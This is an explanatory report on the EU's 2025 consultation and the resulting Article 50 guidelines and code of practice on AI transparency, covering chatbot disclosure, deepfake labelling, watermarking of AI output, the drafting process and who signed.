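# The EU's 2025 consultation on AI transparency: the Article 50 guidelines and code of practice

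## What Article 50 requires and what the Commission asked

The consultation was a questionnaire about Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, ran the consultation from 4 September to 9 October 2025. Article 50 requires companies and public bodies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, and to label deepfakes and some AI-written text. The rules are meant to reduce deception, impersonation and misinformation.

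Article 50 leaves a good deal open. Lawmakers did not define "interaction", for instance, or explain how a company should establish that its AI system is obviously an AI system. The Commission had to fill such gaps in a set of guidelines and a code of practice, and it used the questionnaire to gather material for both. Since 2 August 2026, companies that breach the article can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

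### Who must do what

Article 50 divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider is a company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission gives examples in the guidelines. A media outlet whose editors write about current events with AI is a deployer, but its individual journalists are not. A company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether to use AI is not a deployer, and neither is an online platform that only carries other people's AI images. Students who write their homework with AI do not have to label it. A company that builds an image generator and makes deepfakes with it is both a provider and a deployer.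 A provider outside the EU falls under the Act if people use its system's output in the EU, unless that use was incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised.

Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, voice assistants and companion robots, to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, given the situation in which the system is used. There is also an exception for systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself. The European Commission goes further than the article's wording for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as making bookings or handling correspondence. It says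 an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will interact with a person, it must build the agent to identify itself whenever such an interaction is reasonably likely.

Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark the output of systems that generate or manipulate images, audio, video or text. The mark must be machine-readable and show the output's origin, and software must be able to detect the output as AI-made. The technical means must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input are exempt.

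Article 50(3) applies to deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems. Emotion recognition systems infer feelings or intentions from biometric data, while biometric categorisation systems use such data to sort people into groups, for example by age. Deployers must tell the people exposed to a system that it is operating, even if the analysis happens later. This article does not require them to explain why they are using it, though data protection law may. The European Commission's examples are a pop-up before a computer game that records the player's face to capture emotions, and a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age. Giving notice does not make a use lawful, and the Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions even if people are told about it.

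Article 50(4) also requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is AI-made, and to do the same for AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a lighter form of disclosure.

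Article 50(5) governs how and when people receive all these notices. The information must be clear and distinguishable, reach each person no later than their own first interaction or exposure, and comply with any accessibility rules that already apply to the product. A label at the start of a video is therefore not enough if viewers are likely to join halfway through. A sentence in the terms of use does not count either, because people often don't read them.

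### Why there are two documents

Article 96(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the transparency duties, and Article 50(7) requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice on detecting and labelling AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines and Code of Practice on transparent AI systems*, a set of questions and answers that accompanied the consultation, the guidelines cover all of Article 50 and settle scope, definitions and exceptions. The code supplies practical measures for Article 50(2) and (4) only, and a company that signs it can rely on it to show compliance. Because Article 50(5) governs how every notice is given, the code has to satisfy that paragraph too.

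| Paragraph | Subject | Who must act | Where the detail is | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | AI interaction | Provider | Guidelines | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Marking | Provider | Guidelines and code | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| 50(3) | Emotion recognition, biometric categorisation | Deployer | Guidelines | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(4) | Deepfakes, public-interest text | Deployer | Guidelines and code | 2 August 2026 |

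The later date for marking comes from a separate amending law, the AI Omnibus. The provider of a chatbot that also generates images could use the extra months to mark its output, but from August it had to ensure the chatbot was identified as AI.

The guidelines were therefore the only place where a view on chatbot notices could take effect. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began. Its cover note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), explained that formal adoption would wait until all translations were ready and that the guidelines would be applicable only from then. The web page that now carries them, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations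 for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offers 23 language versions and mentions adoption but gives no date for it.

### The questionnaire

In a press release of 4 September 2025, *Commission launches consultation to develop guidelines and Code of Practice*, the European Commission invited AI companies, public bodies, researchers, civil society, supervisory authorities and citizens to respond. It first set a deadline of 2 October and then extended it by a week. The same deadline applied to a separate call for people who wanted to help draft the code.

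Several respondents have published their replies under the questionnaire's title, *Stakeholder consultation on transparency requirements for certain AI systems under Article 50*. They include Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group; AFME (2025), which represents banks and other firms in Europe's wholesale financial markets; the German Bar Association (2025); and Kwarkye, Kennedy and colleagues at the University of Galway's School of Law. Together, these copies show the full questionnaire.

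The consultation form, available only in English, had 24 questions in five sections: four on AI interaction, five on marking, three on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, eight on deepfakes and public-interest text, and four on Article 50(5), other laws and the future code. Respondents could skip any question. Many of the questions were tables. In the first, respondents could list up to ten AI systems. For each, they chose from menus whether it interacts directly with people and whether this is obvious, and justified each choice in at most 500 characters, roughly 75 words. Respondents used other tables to list notification techniques, marking tools and examples of deepfakes. The open questions mostly asked which points needed clarification, with limits of 400 or 500 characters. The last, on recommendations for the code, allowed 750.

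A form like this suits respondents with products to list or a technique to recommend. Officials can copy the resulting examples straight into guidelines, and the final guidelines contain many boxed examples. The form is poorly suited to making an argument. Homo Digitalis had four points to make about AI interaction but could fit only two in the box, so it pasted its full answer into a field meant for extra examples under the previous question. It did the same, at much greater length, with its views on deepfakes and public interest. AFME answered three of the 24 questions, in clipped phrases. The form included no request for evidence on whether people recognise an AI system when they meet one, although the exception in Article 50(1) depends on that.

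The AI Office promised on the consultation form to publish a summary of the results, using aggregated data and quoting no respondent. As of early December 2026, searches had not found it, so the number of replies and their spread across groups are unconfirmed. Malta's data protection authority reported in IDPC's *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025) that the Commission had released such an analysis, by the Centre for European Policy Studies, for two earlier AI Act consultations. When the Commission put the draft guidelines out for comment in May 2026, it wrote in *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026) that the draft took earlier input into account, but it did not specify which input. The published replies come from organisations that chose to publish them, so they can show which arguments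 were made but not how common each one was.

### When is it obvious that one is dealing with AI?

Homo Digitalis filled in the first table on 8 October 2025 with six systems used in Greece: the government's chatbot myAIgov, Alpha Bank's phone banking line, the chatbots of Eurobank, the National Bank of Greece and the clothing retailer Zara, and the telecoms company Cosmote's digital tour guide to archaeological sites. In its written explanations, it called the interaction obvious in all six cases.

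Five of the six explanations have the same flaw, which is that they rely on the provider's own notice to show that the interaction is obvious. The explanation for the government chatbot is that its name contains "AI" and users see a clear statement that they are not talking to a human. For the two banks' chatbots, it is that each introduces itself as the bank's digital assistant. A provider that displays such a notice has already met the duty in Article 50(1) and does not need the exception, which is for systems that people would recognise as AI without being told. If a notice could make an interaction "obvious", a provider might claim the exception and drop the notice, and the interaction would then no longer be obvious.

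Only the phone line properly tests the exception. It screens callers' requests and passes them to a human agent without telling callers that they are dealing with a digital assistant. Homo Digitalis argued that the context makes this plain because businesses are widely known to use automated messages to take and forward requests. The group seems to have been less sure than this argument suggests. The answer it appears to have selected for this entry is "Depends on the circumstances and context", and its explanation ends by calling for a special phone menu for the elderly. Its position is lenient for a digital rights group and fits poorly with the rest of its submission, which recommends an introductory message, a persistent AI badge and a clear signal when a human takes over.

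Other respondents to the consultation were more doubtful about the test itself. The German Bar Association wrote in October 2025 that a website chatbot labelled with the company's name and the word "bot" is often obviously an AI system, but that this changes if minors are part of the audience. It rejected "Hello, I am Siri" as a notice, even though many users know what Siri is. It asked the Commission for categories of cases that would generally count as obvious and categories that would not. Kwarkye and colleagues called the standard subjective and questioned whether an elderly person who is cautious but unfamiliar with AI would count as "well-informed, observant and circumspect". They too wanted a list of scenarios.

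Industry was more concerned about procedure and too many notices. On 8 October 2025, AFME asked how a firm should decide whether it is obvious that a user is interacting with AI, and how it should record that decision. It also warned that notices could irritate users as cookie banners do. On the same day, the software industry association BSA (2025) asked the Commission to confirm that a simple disclosure at the start of an interaction is enough. *Key recommendations for the forthcoming EC Guidelines on Article 50 AI Act*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called it unclear whether telling users once, at sign-up, is enough for AI features inside programming tools. The paper is undated but predates the draft guidelines.

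The European Commission's final guidelines of July 2026 interpreted the exception narrowly. A provider that wants to use it must work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside the target audience, and then assess how well-informed and observant an average member of that group is. The expected level is lower if the group includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, and can be higher if the group is purely professional. The exception applies only where "almost no doubt" remains for that average person. A provider cannot rely on it where the general public can reach the system, including vulnerable people for whom the system's nature is less obvious.

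The Commission lists cases that are obvious and cases that are not, as some respondents had asked. The obvious cases include coding assistants available only to professional developers, internal assistants for trained staff, and computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game. Lifelike robot pets, realistic avatars in virtual reality and helpdesk chatbots are on the second list. The first list also includes AI built into home appliances, which is hard to reconcile with the rule about the general public because children and elderly people use them. The Commission presumably thought that nobody would mistake an appliance for a person. If so, a case can be obvious even when vulnerable people use the system, provided they are unlikely to be confused.

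BSA got most of what it wanted, since a single prominent notice before the first interaction will usually suffice, though the European Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companions. The information has to appear at least at the start of each session, so a notice at sign-up alone is not enough. The Commission only partly answers AFME's question about records. The provider must be able to "demonstrate" that the interaction is obvious, but the Commission does not prescribe a form for doing so.

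Whether Alpha Bank must tell callers to its phone line that they are interacting with AI depends first on what technology answers the call, which the submission does not specify. Simple rule-based replies are not AI systems under the Act, so a line that plays a recording and offers numbered options would not require a notice. If AI interprets what the caller says, the next question is whether that counts as interaction. The German Bar Association had asked the Commission about almost the same case, a system that only forwards a request and estimates the waiting time. The guidelines do not mention that case, but they define interaction as a two-way exchange, possibly a single one, in which the system responds with content or actions suited to the context. A line that interprets a spoken request and routes the call accordingly fits that definition fairly well.

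The exception would then almost certainly fail. A bank's callers are the general public, and Homo Digitalis itself singled out the elderly among them as needing special care. The European Commission states in the guidelines that general awareness of AI systems does not mean people recognise them in a given interaction, which weakens Homo Digitalis's main argument that everyone knows about automated phone lines. The line would need a spoken statement at the start of the call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone would not be enough by itself. Even the two banks' chatbots may need clearer disclosures, because the Commission lists generic references to an "assistant" among the signals that are too unclear to count. It does not say whether "digital assistant" is any clearer.

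Homo Digitalis had also asked when the duty to inform extends to the deployer, since customers mostly encounter AI systems through the businesses that use them. Article 50(1) places this duty only on the provider. According to Homo Digitalis, all of Greece's major banks use the same phone system. A bank that had its line developed and runs it under its own name is the provider and must add the announcement. If the bank only uses a product that a supplier markets under the supplier's name, the supplier must add it.

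## How the code was drafted and what "voluntary" means

The Commission wrote the guidelines itself, but six outside experts drafted the code between November 2025 and June 2026, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Signing the code is voluntary, but four industry associations complained in July 2026 that the Commission was about to turn it into a standard for non-signatories too.

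### Who could take part

On 4 September 2025, the day the questionnaire opened, the AI Office issued its call for participants, *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). The office invited providers of generative AI systems, makers of marking and detection tools, associations of deployers, civil society organisations, academic experts and "other relevant organisations". It could also admit observers.

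The call treated the two groups with legal duties differently. A company that builds an image generator could apply in its own name, while a newspaper or an advertiser was expected to take part through an association. This was practical, because any business that uses an AI system to make a deepfake is a deployer, and no working group could include them all. But unlike AI developers, an association has to agree on a position its members share before it speaks, and a publisher that uses AI heavily may want different rules from one that hardly uses it.

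The process eventually involved more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They came from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and the member states, along with external observers. The Commission does not break the figure down by group there or list the media as a separate category, so news organisations presumably took part through deployers' associations or as rightsholders.

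The six experts worked in two groups, one for each section of the code. Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess led the group on marking and detection, which concerns providers. Anja Bechmann, Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan led the group on labelling, which concerns deployers. *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the first group's leaders had more technical backgrounds, while the second group's came from media studies and law.

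The AI Office appointed the experts, organised the meetings and collected written comments. The experts wrote the text and presented each draft in their own names, as chairs and vice-chairs. They were independent, but the Commission had chosen them, would later judge whether their code was adequate, and was meanwhile writing the guidelines that define many of the code's terms. A draft that the Commission disliked was therefore unlikely to be useful.

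### The timetable

The AI Office had expected the drafting to start in October 2025 and take about ten months, but it took just over seven. Several of the dates below come from *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*, a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation.

| Date | Code | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Opening plenary | |
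| 17–18 November 2025 | First workshops | |
| 17 December 2025 | First draft, with comments until 23 January | |
| January 2026 | Second round of workshops | |
| 5 March 2026 | Second draft, with comments until 30 March | |
| May 2026 | Third round of meetings | Draft on 8 May, with comments until 3 June |
| 10 June 2026 | Final code | |
| 8–9 July 2026 | Commission and AI Board find the code adequate | |
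| 20 July 2026 | | Commission approves the content |
| 22 July 2026 | Deadline for the first list of signatories | |

The first workshops began on 17 November, when the marking group discussed which techniques were feasible and effective, how they could work together, and what role standards should play. On 18 November, a joint meeting of both groups considered how marks and labels relate to each other and to other EU laws, and how uniform the rules should be. Later that day, the labelling group met separately and debated whether duties should depend on risk, whether harmless uses should be exempt, how much AI involvement should trigger a label, and who along the chain from AI developer to publisher should be responsible.

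Some participants in the labelling group also worried about "information fatigue", meaning that people stop noticing labels when they see too many. The banking association AFME had made a similar point about chatbot notices in its October 2025 reply to the questionnaire. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025), the official report on these meetings, attributes none of the arguments to a named organisation. It records that the experts presented "preliminary reflections" at all three meetings. They had therefore begun to form views before most participants had spoken, as might be expected with the first draft due only four weeks later.

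Participants then had just over five weeks, including the Christmas holidays, to comment on that draft, and 25 days to comment on the second. *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (European Commission, 2026) credits the revision to written feedback from "hundreds of participants and observers", the January workshops, and contributions from member states and members of the European Parliament. It describes the new version as simpler, more flexible and less burdensome for signatories.

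Member states contributed through the AI Board, where they coordinate how they apply the AI Act. The experts presented the second draft to the Board on 20 March 2026 and answered questions, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). By then the Board had sent in comments from national governments. The Parliament was involved through a working group that monitors how the Act is put into practice, made up of members of its committees on the internal market and on civil liberties. The European Parliament records that representatives of the two drafting groups reported to it on 4 February and exchanged views with members. The AI Board had to assess the finished code, but the Parliament had no vote on it.

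The Commission prepared the guidelines while the code was being drafted. It published the *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (European Commission, 2026) on 8 May, when the code was still in its second draft. The comment period on the guidelines closed on 3 June, a week before the final code appeared, so companies had to comment on the Commission's definitions without knowing which measures the code would attach to them. The experts had to finish the code before the Commission had settled those definitions. On 24 June, Garina noted in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026) that basic questions, such as where ordinary editing ends and a deepfake begins, still depended on case-by-case assessment.

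The Commission approved the guidelines on 20 July. Organisations that wanted to be on the first list of signatories had to submit their forms by 6 p.m. on 22 July, so they had two days to read the final interpretation of the duties they were committing to meet. They could sign later without penalty, but they would then miss the list published before the duties began.

### What a signature is worth

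An organisation can sign section 1 on marking, section 2 on labelling, or both. Someone who can bind the organisation, such as a senior executive, must sign the form. Signing had no special effect until the Commission issued a favourable opinion on 8 July and the AI Board did the same on 9 July. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the code as the second to pass such an assessment, after the 2025 code for general-purpose AI models.

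The main benefit for signatories is a narrower inspection. The European Commission states in the final guidelines that it and the national authorities will focus on whether a signatory has carried out the code's measures. An authority may also treat those measures as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A signatory that opts out of part of the code loses the benefit for that part.

A provider or deployer that does not sign the code must show by "other adequate means" that it complies, and explain how its own measures meet the legal duties. The Commission gives the example of a gap analysis comparing those measures with the ones in the code. It also warns that non-signatories will probably have to supply more detailed information. Authorities may make more requests to providers for information and access to test whether their marking works, and may also question deployers about their labels.

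Signing the code does not settle whether a company complies with the law, though. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* quotes an official formula under which adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and Faegre Drinker warns its clients that signing is no safe harbour. Lawmakers wrote more bluntly in a recital to the AI Omnibus, part of its explanatory preamble, that codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity (Council of the EU, 2026). Where EU law does grant such a presumption, as it does for products built to certain technical standards, an authority must assume that the product complies unless it can show otherwise. A signatory to the code has no such protection and can still be in breach if its watermark does not work.

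The Commission's description of the code as a "legally certain" route is therefore somewhat overstated. Signatories get a good idea of which questions the authorities will ask.

The value of signing the code depends on which authorities supervise a company. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, handle most of Article 50. The AI Office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and the Omnibus extends this to providers within the same corporate group. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A big developer with its own model and chatbot will therefore mostly deal with the AI Office whether it signs or not. A smaller company that builds on someone else's model could face authorities in several countries, so it benefits more from a single code that all of them recognise.

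Participants also had reason to want the code to succeed. According to the guidelines, if a code is inadequate, the Commission may issue an implementing act that sets binding common rules for all providers and deployers. This appears to conflict with the recital, in which lawmakers wrote that they were removing the Commission's power to adopt implementing acts from Article 50(7). Both statements can be true only if lawmakers removed the power to approve a code by implementing act but kept the power to replace an inadequate one. The question has no practical effect as long as the code is considered adequate.

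### The complaint about a "compliance floor"

On 3 July 2026, between the publication of the code and the adequacy finding, four technology industry associations wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office. They were BSA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), DOT Europe and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). Their letter, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), responds to the May draft guidelines, although the comment period had closed a month earlier. Four of its five points concern deepfake labels, unclear definitions, marking techniques, and the order in which providers and deployers should have to act.

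Fifth, the associations argued that the draft encouraged regulators to use the code as their "de facto compliance benchmark", and that this would turn a voluntary instrument into a "compliance floor" for every provider and deployer, whether or not they had signed it. They asked the Commission to measure compliance only against what the Act clearly requires.

Elsewhere in the same letter, the associations used the code as a benchmark. They wanted the guidelines to adopt its definition of "very short text", to accept a single marking measure for lower-risk outputs "in line with the Code of Practice", and to follow it in recognising that text watermarks are less reliable. This does not quite contradict their objection to the code serving as a minimum, since here they were content for it to limit what regulators could demand. But a regulator that accepts the code as authoritative on those limits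 will probably also consult it when deciding what is enough to comply.

No public reply to the letter had come to light by early December 2026. The Commission's general position appears in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of answers it published after the adequacy finding. There it describes the code as a voluntary tool and accepts that companies may comply by other means. It explains the extra requests for information by saying there is "less transparency" about how non-signatories comply. On this view, the additional scrutiny makes up for missing information and does not impose a stricter standard.

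The associations did not get what they wanted in the final guidelines, which were approved seventeen days after the letter. The guidelines confirm that alternative means are acceptable, but they also contain the gap analysis, so even companies that have rejected the code are compared against it. The Commission does not state that every gap is a breach, so a company could list the differences and argue that its own method satisfies Article 50 just as well.

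For marking, that argument would be hard to win. According to Faegre Drinker, the Commission and the AI Board concluded that no single technique can currently meet all four of the Act's requirements for marking. A provider that relies on one technique would have to persuade an authority that this conclusion is wrong or does not apply to its product. The Commission's question-and-answer page about the code also supports the associations, because it distinguishes purely voluntary measures from those that are "mandatory and required for compliance with the legal obligations". If a measure is required for compliance with the Act, a company cannot avoid it by declining to sign the code.

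The complaint is weaker for labelling, because the authority can check directly whether a label the deployer designed itself is clear and appears in time. This reduces the need for a common technical method, and so the need to compare everything with the code.

Law firms have mostly reached the same practical conclusion as the associations, but in calmer terms. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* calls the guidelines and code "voluntary in name, important in practice". Faegre Drinker writes that refusing to sign is not a breach but will probably be the more demanding route. How demanding it is depends on how strictly each authority applies the rules, which may vary.

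### Who signed

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, about half of them small and new companies, according to the European Commission's page on the signatories. By 18 November the number had risen to 266. Of these, 103 had signed section 1 and 219 had signed section 2, so 56 had signed both.

Most of the best-known Western model developers signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These six signed only section 1, which covers marking what their systems produce. If they make deepfakes themselves, for instance for advertising, they will have to show by other means that they label them properly. The image company Getty Images, the image-generator developer Black Forest Labs, the computer maker Lenovo and the airline Lufthansa signed both sections.

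The total for section 1 overstates the number of AI providers, because companies that make marking tools or supply models can sign that section even though Article 50(2) does not apply to them. The section 2 total is also inflated, because it separately counts seven local offices of the advertising agency McCann and seven of the media agency Universal Media.

The deployers that have signed Section 2 include the jeweller Bulgari, the energy company Iberdrola, the advertising group Dentsu, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors and many small consultancies and agencies. Few news organisations have signed, and most of those are Lithuanian, such as Delfi, 15min and Lrytas, or Greek, such as Alter Ego Media and Dimokratia. No national public broadcaster has signed. One likely reason is the exemption for AI-written text under editorial responsibility. The exemption does not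 cover deepfakes, so a broadcaster that uses AI-made video may still have duties under this section.

Several large companies were missing from both columns in November, including Amazon, Apple, Adobe, the image-generator company Midjourney and xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were also absent. The Commission gives no reasons, and a missing name does not prove a refusal, since the code remains open for signature. But the duties apply whether or not a company signs. The extra time for marking ran out on 2 December 2026, so any of these companies that offers a generative system in the EU must now be able to show that its marking is good enough.

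## Marking AI output so that machines can detect it

Article 50(2) requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The provider may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Most of the argument over the code's first section was about how far these qualifications relax the requirement.

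The final code, which the European Commission published in June 2026, explains the four qualities that Article 50 requires of marking. Marking is reliable if detection software can accurately tell the provider's output from other content. It is robust if it survives deliberate attacks and ordinary processing, such as compression or cropping. It is interoperable if detection works across companies' systems, and effective if people can obtain a detection result and understand it. The code sets no maximum error rate, so a provider has to show that its error rate is low without knowing what figure an authority will accept.

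### What the techniques can do

Signed metadata is a record stored with a file. The code requires it to show whether AI generated or altered the content, and to carry a digital signature and usually a time stamp. Software can check the signature to see who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it since. After the final code appeared, IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, noted that the only technology fitting this description is C2PA, an industry standard for recording where content came from. Any C2PA-compatible program can read such a record, whichever company wrote it. Because the record is separate from the content, the signature cannot stop someone from deleting it, and a screenshot does not include it.

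A watermark makes small changes to the content itself, such as its pixels, sound samples or word choices. People do not notice these changes, but software can find them even after moderate editing. This usually requires a detector made for that particular watermark, and the company behind the watermark may not share the detector.

In fingerprinting, the provider reduces each output to a short description, stores it, and compares it with any file that someone later submits. Because nothing is added to the content, there is no mark to strip out, and the comparison tolerates some editing. But the provider can recognise only what it has recorded, and the database grows with every output. Logging, usually used for text, works in a similar way but stores the output word for word. The provider therefore keeps copies of what people have produced with the system, and thorough rewording can defeat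 the comparison. Under the code, a provider may use either technique as an extra but cannot rely on them alone.

In a hypothetical case, an image generator produces a realistic picture of a flooded railway station, with signed metadata and a watermark. The user posts it on a social network, whose software compresses the image and discards the metadata. A journalist downloads the copy and opens it in a C2PA reader, which finds nothing. This doesn't show whether the picture is genuine, because the network would also have removed a real photograph's metadata. The watermark is still in the pixels, and the detector from the company that made the generator will find it if the journalist submits the picture there. Another company's detector will find nothing, and the journalist may wrongly conclude that the picture is real.

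The social network has not broken any binding rule of the code by discarding the metadata, because the code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve it.

### Is one layer enough?

In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) called for providers to combine several layers of marking because no single technique met all the legal requirements. They wrote that layered marking was the approach most recommended in the 2025 consultation, for which they counted 187 written submissions, but they did not say how many of these recommended it. In March 2026, *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) set the minimum at two layers.

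Google responded to the second draft with 15 numbered objections. The response is in the German parliament's public lobby register, although each page is headed "Attorney-client privilege", a label for confidential legal advice. It is undated, but comments on that draft closed on 30 March 2026.

Google argued that one format is enough because the Act requires output to be marked "in a machine-readable format", in the singular. It also argued that the four quality requirements are not absolute, so a provider complies if it uses the best single technique, even if that technique has weaknesses that nobody can yet fix. In Google's view, the experts had ignored the qualifications about feasibility and cost, and had turned the requirements into fixed standards that only several layers could meet. Google wanted one mandatory layer, with metadata and watermarks listed as possible methods.

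The grammatical argument is inconclusive, since the same paragraph of the Act refers to providers' "technical solutions" in the plural. The second argument is better, but feasibility also counts against Google. Metadata and watermarks fail in different circumstances, so if a provider can feasibly combine them, a single layer is not the best it can do. Google seems able to combine them, since Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, wrote on the company's behalf that it was adopting C2PA and also developing SynthID, a watermark. Google also warned that metadata could interfere with video playback, and that retaining existing C2PA records would cause delays and take up storage at scale, but it gave no figures for either problem.

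Google also criticised the provision that could one day let a provider use a single technique. The second draft required proof that the technique performed "at least the same, if not superior", and Google asked, "At least the same as what?" The next words in the draft, which Google did not quote, set the standard as the level required by Article 50(2) and the code's own quality rules. But those rules contain no numbers, so the complaint about uncertainty still has some merit.

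News and civil society organisations accepted the experts' premise. IPTC agreed in June 2026 that no existing technique meets all four requirements. In its response to the second draft, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) argued that layered marking also helps satirists and artists, because hidden marks can disclose the use of AI without changing what people see or hear.

The final code keeps two layers for audio, images, video and "containerised" text, meaning text in a file format such as PDF or Word. One layer is enough for free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, which cannot carry metadata. One is also enough for certain physical products that generate mainly instructional content, if technical barriers stop the output from leaving the product.

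The experts made two less obvious concessions. In the second draft, metadata and watermarks each had to meet the quality requirements, despite the premise that neither could do so alone. The final code assesses them together. It also lets a provider justify an alternative technique with its own documented tests until recognised benchmarks exist, whereas the second draft required independent verification.

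### Text and other companies' models

Text is hard to watermark because it offers few places to hide a signal. In one common method, the generator secretly divides its vocabulary in half before each token (a word or word fragment) and slightly favours one half. Human writing would draw on the favoured half about 50% of the time. If the watermark raises this to 60%, about 120 tokens in a 200-token passage will come from the favoured half. Human writing would contain at least that many by chance less than once in 300 passages. In a 50-token passage, the expected number is 30, which human writing would reach about one time in ten.

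The second draft exempted "very short text" without saying how short. The final code sets the threshold at 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, and this is expected to fall as methods improve. Free-form text above the threshold must carry a watermark, even though the watermark is less reliable than in very long texts. Because a false result could mislead people, a provider may restrict the detector for such text to verified experts, including journalists, researchers and regulators.

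In their July 2026 letter, BSA and the three other industry associations still called text watermarking immature and asked for flexibility until it improves. They also cited the code to support using only one measure for lower-risk outputs, but the code has no general exception for low risk.

The letter made a stronger point about companies that build on other companies' models. The watermarking method above requires influencing word selection while the model generates text, so a company that buys access to a model and receives only finished text cannot use it. That company may still be the provider of its own chatbot, and so legally responsible for the marking.

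The final code does not fully solve this problem. It lets providers use marking by the model's developer or a third party, and mentions watermarks that a company can add after generation. But it only encourages model developers to build watermarks into their models, so a small chatbot company could have a binding duty that it can meet only if its supplier chooses to help. Google wanted to delete even this encouragement, arguing that Article 50(2) covers systems, not models, and that model-level marks are less robust and reduce quality.

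WITNESS raised a related problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The first draft required signatories to build a mark into such models during training. WITNESS urged the experts to keep this rule, because private users of a downloaded model have no marking duty and some of them spread disinformation. It proposed that the original developer add the mark, that anyone adapting the model preserve it where possible, and that hosting platforms check for it. The first draft acknowledged a serious limitation of this approach, which is that the key to the watermark has to be shipped with the model, at least implicitly, and this helps anyone who wants to remove the watermark. The final code contains no separate rule for open-weight models.

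### Who can check for a mark

A watermark helps the journalist in the example only if a detector is available. Google argued that the Act requires output to be "detectable" but does not oblige providers to supply a detector. It also warned that public detectors help attackers, who can keep altering an image and resubmitting it until the detector no longer flags it. It asked the experts to delete the requirement to supply a detector or make it voluntary, or at least to limit the detector's answer to "Detected" or "Not Detected".

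On the first point, Google's reading would leave the duty with little practical value, because if a company keeps its detector private, only that company can detect its watermark. The security risk is real, and the final code encourages limits on how often people can submit requests. But it guarantees free access without volume limits to media organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, civil society groups and authorities. Providers will need a way to verify who these users are.

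Detection must be free for everyone else too, with one exception. A provider whose system has fewer than one million monthly users may charge a proportionate fee if detection is expensive to run and a single user makes an unreasonably large number of requests.

Google won some smaller changes. The final code no longer requires confidence scores, nor does it require a detector to be hosted in the EU or run locally. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) still lists the hosting rule, but the published code requires only that users in the EU can access the detector. A provider may retire a detector if it offers a replacement that is at least as good and recognises older marks.

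The journalist's other problem is finding the right detector. The second draft addressed this with an additional, publicly readable watermark that would point to the provider's detection tool. Google called this unproven, especially at scale and for audio, and said it went beyond the Act. It also objected to cooperating on a common detection interface and a shared repository of information, because closed techniques are harder to reverse-engineer and companies have trade secrets to protect.

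Under the final code, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors interoperable, and they can choose how. They can use a standard connection that routes each query to the right detector, put a public "signpost" in the content, run a shared detector that other signatories can join, or propose another solution that works comparably well. The chosen solution must not weaken the other watermarks in the content, a condition that addresses part of Google's security concern.

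### How the rules changed

The table compares the three versions and shows how Google's demands fared. "Optional" includes measures that the code encourages.

| Measure | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 | Google's demand and the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
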